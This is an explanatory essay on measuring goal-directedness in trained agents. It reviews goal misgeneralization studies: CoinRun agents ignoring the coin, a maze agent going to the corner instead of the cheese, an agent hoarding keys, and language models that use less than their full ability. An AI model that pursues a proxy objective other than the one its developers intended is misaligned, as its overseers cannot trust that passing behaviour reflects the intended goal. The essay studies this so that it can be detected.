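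Errors in the baseline add up too. A baseline that guesses uniformly among 15 actions needs 3.9 bits to encode each one. An aimless agent that picks at random from only four of them saves 1.9 bits every step, so a tester should first merge actions that have the same effect and leave out those that do nothing.

Nobody appears to have published a compression-based score for agents trained on Procgen. The main obstacle is the goal-based code, which requires predicting how an agent with each candidate goal would play. On a small grid, a program can compute this. For larger games, Langosco and colleagues suggest training an agent on each candidate reward and using the probability that such training would produce the observed behaviour, but they call this intractable. A cruder version would train one agent per goal and allow for slips. Their training runs took about 30 hours each on one graphics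 processor, so 64 goals would take 1,920 hours, or 80 days on a single processor. That is modest by current standards, so computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody has tried it.

### A coin that moves

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

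The agents would have passed any test on the original levels. But an experimenter who labeled their objective as getting the coin, because the reward was for the coin, would have been wrong.

When only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more often. Agents trained without such levels still missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it had some influence on them.

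"Reaching the end of the level" doesn't quite describe the agent's objective either. In another test, the experimenters made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So one training run with one reward produced an agent that moved right and a critic that assigned high values near the wall, and the coin had little effect on either.

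Three further experiments used mazes:

- The mouse trained with its cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Letting the cheese vary within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse relied on location until that region was quite large.
- The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials.
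- The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. With the proportions reversed, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

The last case is the hardest to label. Collecting keys is a step towards the rewarded goal, and when chests are plentiful, nothing leads an agent to treat it as only a means to that goal.

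### Coin or far right?

In the simplified CoinRun, suppose the tester has two candidate goals, "coin" and "far right". Both imply the same moves on the training levels, so both save 55 bits a level. If "far right" is 3 bits shorter to specify, it is favored by eight to one, whether the tester has seen one training level or ten thousand.

Now the tester moves the coin to a ledge halfway along. For the first 20 steps, moving right still serves both goals. Then the agent runs past the coin and keeps moving right for the remaining 20 steps, when an agent seeking the coin would turn back.

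| Goal in the description | Saved per training level | Saved per altered level |
|---|---|---|
| Far right, slips on 10% of steps | 55 bits | 55 bits |
| Coin, slips on 10% of steps | 55 bits | −28 bits |
| Coin, slip rate fitted to the altered levels | – | 6 bits |

One altered level separates the goals by more than 80 bits. A measure that scores "far right" higher here is correct, even though the experimenter never rewarded going far right. A tester who checked the result against the training reward would count a correct answer as a mistake.

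In the last row, "coin" is the only candidate objective. The code can still save a little by modelling the agent as a coin-seeker that errs on more than half its steps. Over ten altered levels, the saving comes to about 60 bits, far more than chance would produce. The tester would therefore mistake an agent that competently pursues something else for one that weakly pursues the coin.

This kind of test can be circular. If the tester watches the agent on altered levels, decides that its goal is "far right", and then checks that the score identifies "far right" as the goal on the same levels, the result mostly repeats what the tester already saw. The label has to come from other evidence, such as the agent's behavior on a separate set of levels or the network's internals.

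Relabelling the objective doesn't fix another problem with CoinRun, which is that the reflex "run right and jump when something is in the way" may predict the agent about as well as the goal does. Such a reflex would also make the agent run on through a permeable wall. Unless some levels require moving left to reach the right-hand end, a good goal-free code could reasonably classify this trained agent as a device. The maze is a better test because the route to the corner often leads away from it.

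### Several goals in one agent

Even in the maze, "goes to the corner" is too simple a description. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Its choice could be predicted 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to pursue nearby cheese.

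Recording the outcome takes 0.86 bits per maze if the observer knows only the 71.4 per cent figure, and about 0.67 bits with the distance rule. Over 5,000 mazes the rule saves roughly 960 bits, many times what it takes to write down its few coefficients. So "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" is a better description than either goal alone, and a tester with a list of single goals would miss the best description. Orseau and colleagues' switching prior would help, but it treats every change of goal as unpredictable, while the mouse's choices were partly predictable from the maze.

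Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations and found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the point where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases. With activity from a maze that had its cheese in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to a place the experimenters had chosen. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

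This label avoids the circularity because it doesn't come from the moves used to compute the score. It is incomplete, though, because the researchers found a representation of the cheese but not one of the corner.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, got labels by having agents choose between objects. They trained agents in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again on a different object. Afterwards they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair.

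If an agent has stable preferences, one number per object should be enough to predict its choices:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the noisy choice rule behind MEG, with the scores as utilities. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7 per cent of the time, averaged over agents that had trained with only one object in the maze. Training had not required these agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together.

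The agents' preferences often didn't match their most recent goal. Features that an agent had learned to value in its first round of training kept some of their value after the second, even when the second reward didn't depend on them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more after the second round and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. The reward in the last training run therefore only partly describes such an agent's objective.

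Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Both experiments used convolutional networks in mazes, so a general rule about which features such networks respond to can't replace testing the particular agent. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

Their study also comes closer than any other to measuring code length for agents of this kind. They built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history, with 57 fitted parameters shared among 298 agents, and scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed outcome frequencies and its predicted probabilities. This divergence equals the extra code length per episode from encoding outcomes with the predicted probabilities instead of the observed frequencies. The model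 predicted outcomes better than uniform guessing and better than versions that used only the last round of training. But it encodes only which object the agent reached, not the moves it made, and the study didn't compare it with any goal-free model stronger than uniform guessing. The results therefore can't show whether the agents pursued the objects or reacted to them.

### Training agents whose label can be trusted

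A tester could also try to make the label true by choosing the right training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "non-distinguishing" if every optimal policy for a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels never discourages the proxy. The levels that can help are "distinguishing" ones, where some optimal policy for the proxy does badly on the true goal.

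They built three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents whose cheese was usually in the corner kept going to the corner unless about 10 per cent of training levels had it elsewhere. The keys-and-chests game needed a similar share. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. Rare levels don't help because an agent that fails on one level in a thousand loses almost no reward, so training does little to correct it.

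Their remedy is an adversary that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and trains the agent on them. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version, which used the true best possible result for each level, worked in all three games at every share above zero they tried. With weaker estimates of the best result, the adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

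These games have two advantages over Procgen for testing a score. A graph algorithm finds the best possible result for each level, which makes the computationally demanding part of a goal-based code feasible. The experimenter can also train a series of agents with more and more levels that distinguish "corner" from "cheese", and a sound score should move from "corner" to "cheese" along the series, though nobody has run that test.

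The definition of a non-distinguishing level doesn't require optimal policies for the true goal to succeed at the proxy, and they may well fail at it. If the proxy allows fewer policies than the true goal, it gives sharper predictions about an agent that follows it, as a narrow goal region did in the CliffWorld experiment of MacDermott and colleagues. "Corner" could then score higher than the training reward even on unaltered levels.

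### Plans inside the network

None of these labels shows whether the agent plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had learned by trial and error over 250 million steps and had no built-in search.

The experimenters trained linear classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the experimenters made the agent wait before its first move.

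Reading a plan from the network doesn't prove that the agent uses it, so they also changed the plans. In 200 levels with a short route and a long one, they added signals to the network that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which layer they altered. With random signals of similar strength, it did so about 30 per cent of the time. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the success rate was lower, at 56 to 81 per cent, but still well above the rate with random signals.

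That is much better evidence of planning than a table of moves, and it would be a useful label for testing a score meant to separate planners from agents that act on reflex. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps early in training and found that the ability to use extra thinking time emerged together with the decodable plans. A tester could score the same snapshots. One classifier rated Taxi agents lower the longer they trained, and a tester could use snapshots like these to check whether such a drop corresponds to any change inside the agent.

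Finding a readable plan inside a model is weaker evidence than showing that changing the supposed plan changes the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, and only one of the models it examines, Gemma-3-27B, passes the stricter test.

### Weak goal or weak ability?

An agent that fails may lack the goal or the skill. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a clear case of missing skill, again in Sokoban. On a 40-by-40 level, the network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent never solved the puzzle. When the experimenters adjusted the weights so that the plan could spread further, the agent solved it. There is no reason to think this adjustment changed the agent's goal.

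The original agent would score as barely goal-directed on that level under a compression-based measure, unless the description could include the limit. Suppose a walker in a large maze makes 1,000 moves. It plans perfectly for the 300 moves made within 12 squares of the exit and moves at random for the other 700. An ε-greedy code with one slip rate for the whole maze saves about 170 bits. If the code can also specify "plans from at most 12 squares away", which takes perhaps 6 bits, it saves 594. Both codes specify the same goal, but the first misses most of the savings because it models the walker's ability poorly.

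Agents of every skill level are easy to produce. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents, each on only 20 levels, and tested them on 500 new ones. It aimed to predict from an agent's weights how well it would generalise, but a similar collection could show how a goal-directedness score changes with skill when the reward stays the same.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal and ability directly. They ask how much of its ability an agent uses:

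GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average return on a task, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_able is the highest return that an agent with the same abilities could earn. A score of 1 means the agent performs as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly.

R_able is difficult to determine, and they estimate it from subtasks. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has an error of about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements help. They first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. Then they simulate a model that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest.

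Towers of two blocks chosen at random from five average 15 centimetres, and towers of the tallest two average 17.5. Suppose the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.2 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5. It has achieved 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 per cent, of the possible gain over chance, but its GD is 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 per cent. The figures differ because its measuring skill is limited.

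The tests, run in the spring of 2025, covered models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that newer ones have long since overtaken. Most didn't use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to a given plan but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower than its building skill would suggest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its full ability.

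The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on small tasks than on large ones. If it falls equally short of its ability on both, R_able is too low and the model appears fully goal-directed. The formula also becomes unstable when an agent's abilities are barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Because the method uses returns, it would also classify a policy that always repeats the best single action in an Atari game as goal-directed.

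Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including MEG and the agent-versus-device probability, for not isolating goals from capabilities. The criticism is justified for known-utility MEG, which depends only on average reward. A tester could apply their remedy to a compression-based score by measuring the agent's limits on separate subtasks and building them into the goal-based code beforehand. The code then wouldn't have to fit those limits to the behaviour it is scoring.

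### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests one agent at varying levels of difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, received a grid as text and had to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no walls to being a full maze without loops. Each of the 30 combinations of size and wall layout had ten grids, and the agent walked each grid ten times. The search algorithm A* supplied the best moves for comparison.

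The share of best moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in full mazes. Mirroring, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. These changes are also good controls for a compression-based score, since they shouldn't affect it.

The percentages don't translate simply into bits, because adding walls lowers accuracy but increases the evidence in each correct move. In a maze without loops, one move is best at each square, so 67 per cent accuracy saves about 0.55 bits a move over uniform guessing. On most squares of an open grid, two moves tie for best, and breaking the tie at random limits the saving from perfect play to 1 bit. The model would save as much in a maze with only 81 per cent accuracy.

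A language model gets its goal from the prompt, but its training can still interfere with that goal. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of walks, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of walks. The study suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal" therefore describes this agent's objective well but incompletely, much as "corner" did for the mouse.

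The study also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal map of the grid. Classifiers decoded a rough version of this map from the model's activity, and 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The share was 88 per cent on grids with few walls and 37 per cent in full mazes. If the map had the agent and goal in random places, any given move would look right about half the time on an open grid and a quarter of the time in a maze, so the decoded maps seem to explain some of the mistakes. Over all moves, however, the real grid predicted the model's choices better than the decoded one did. Simple attempts to change the model's behaviour by altering its activity at a single layer also failed, so it isn't certain that the model uses the decoded map.

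Because the decoded maps are blurry, the study also counted a move as correct if it was best for any of the three, five or ten most likely positions of the agent and goal. Accuracy rose, but it would also have risen for an agent moving at random. Specifying one of ten positions takes up to 3.3 bits, which is more than can be saved in describing any single move on a grid.
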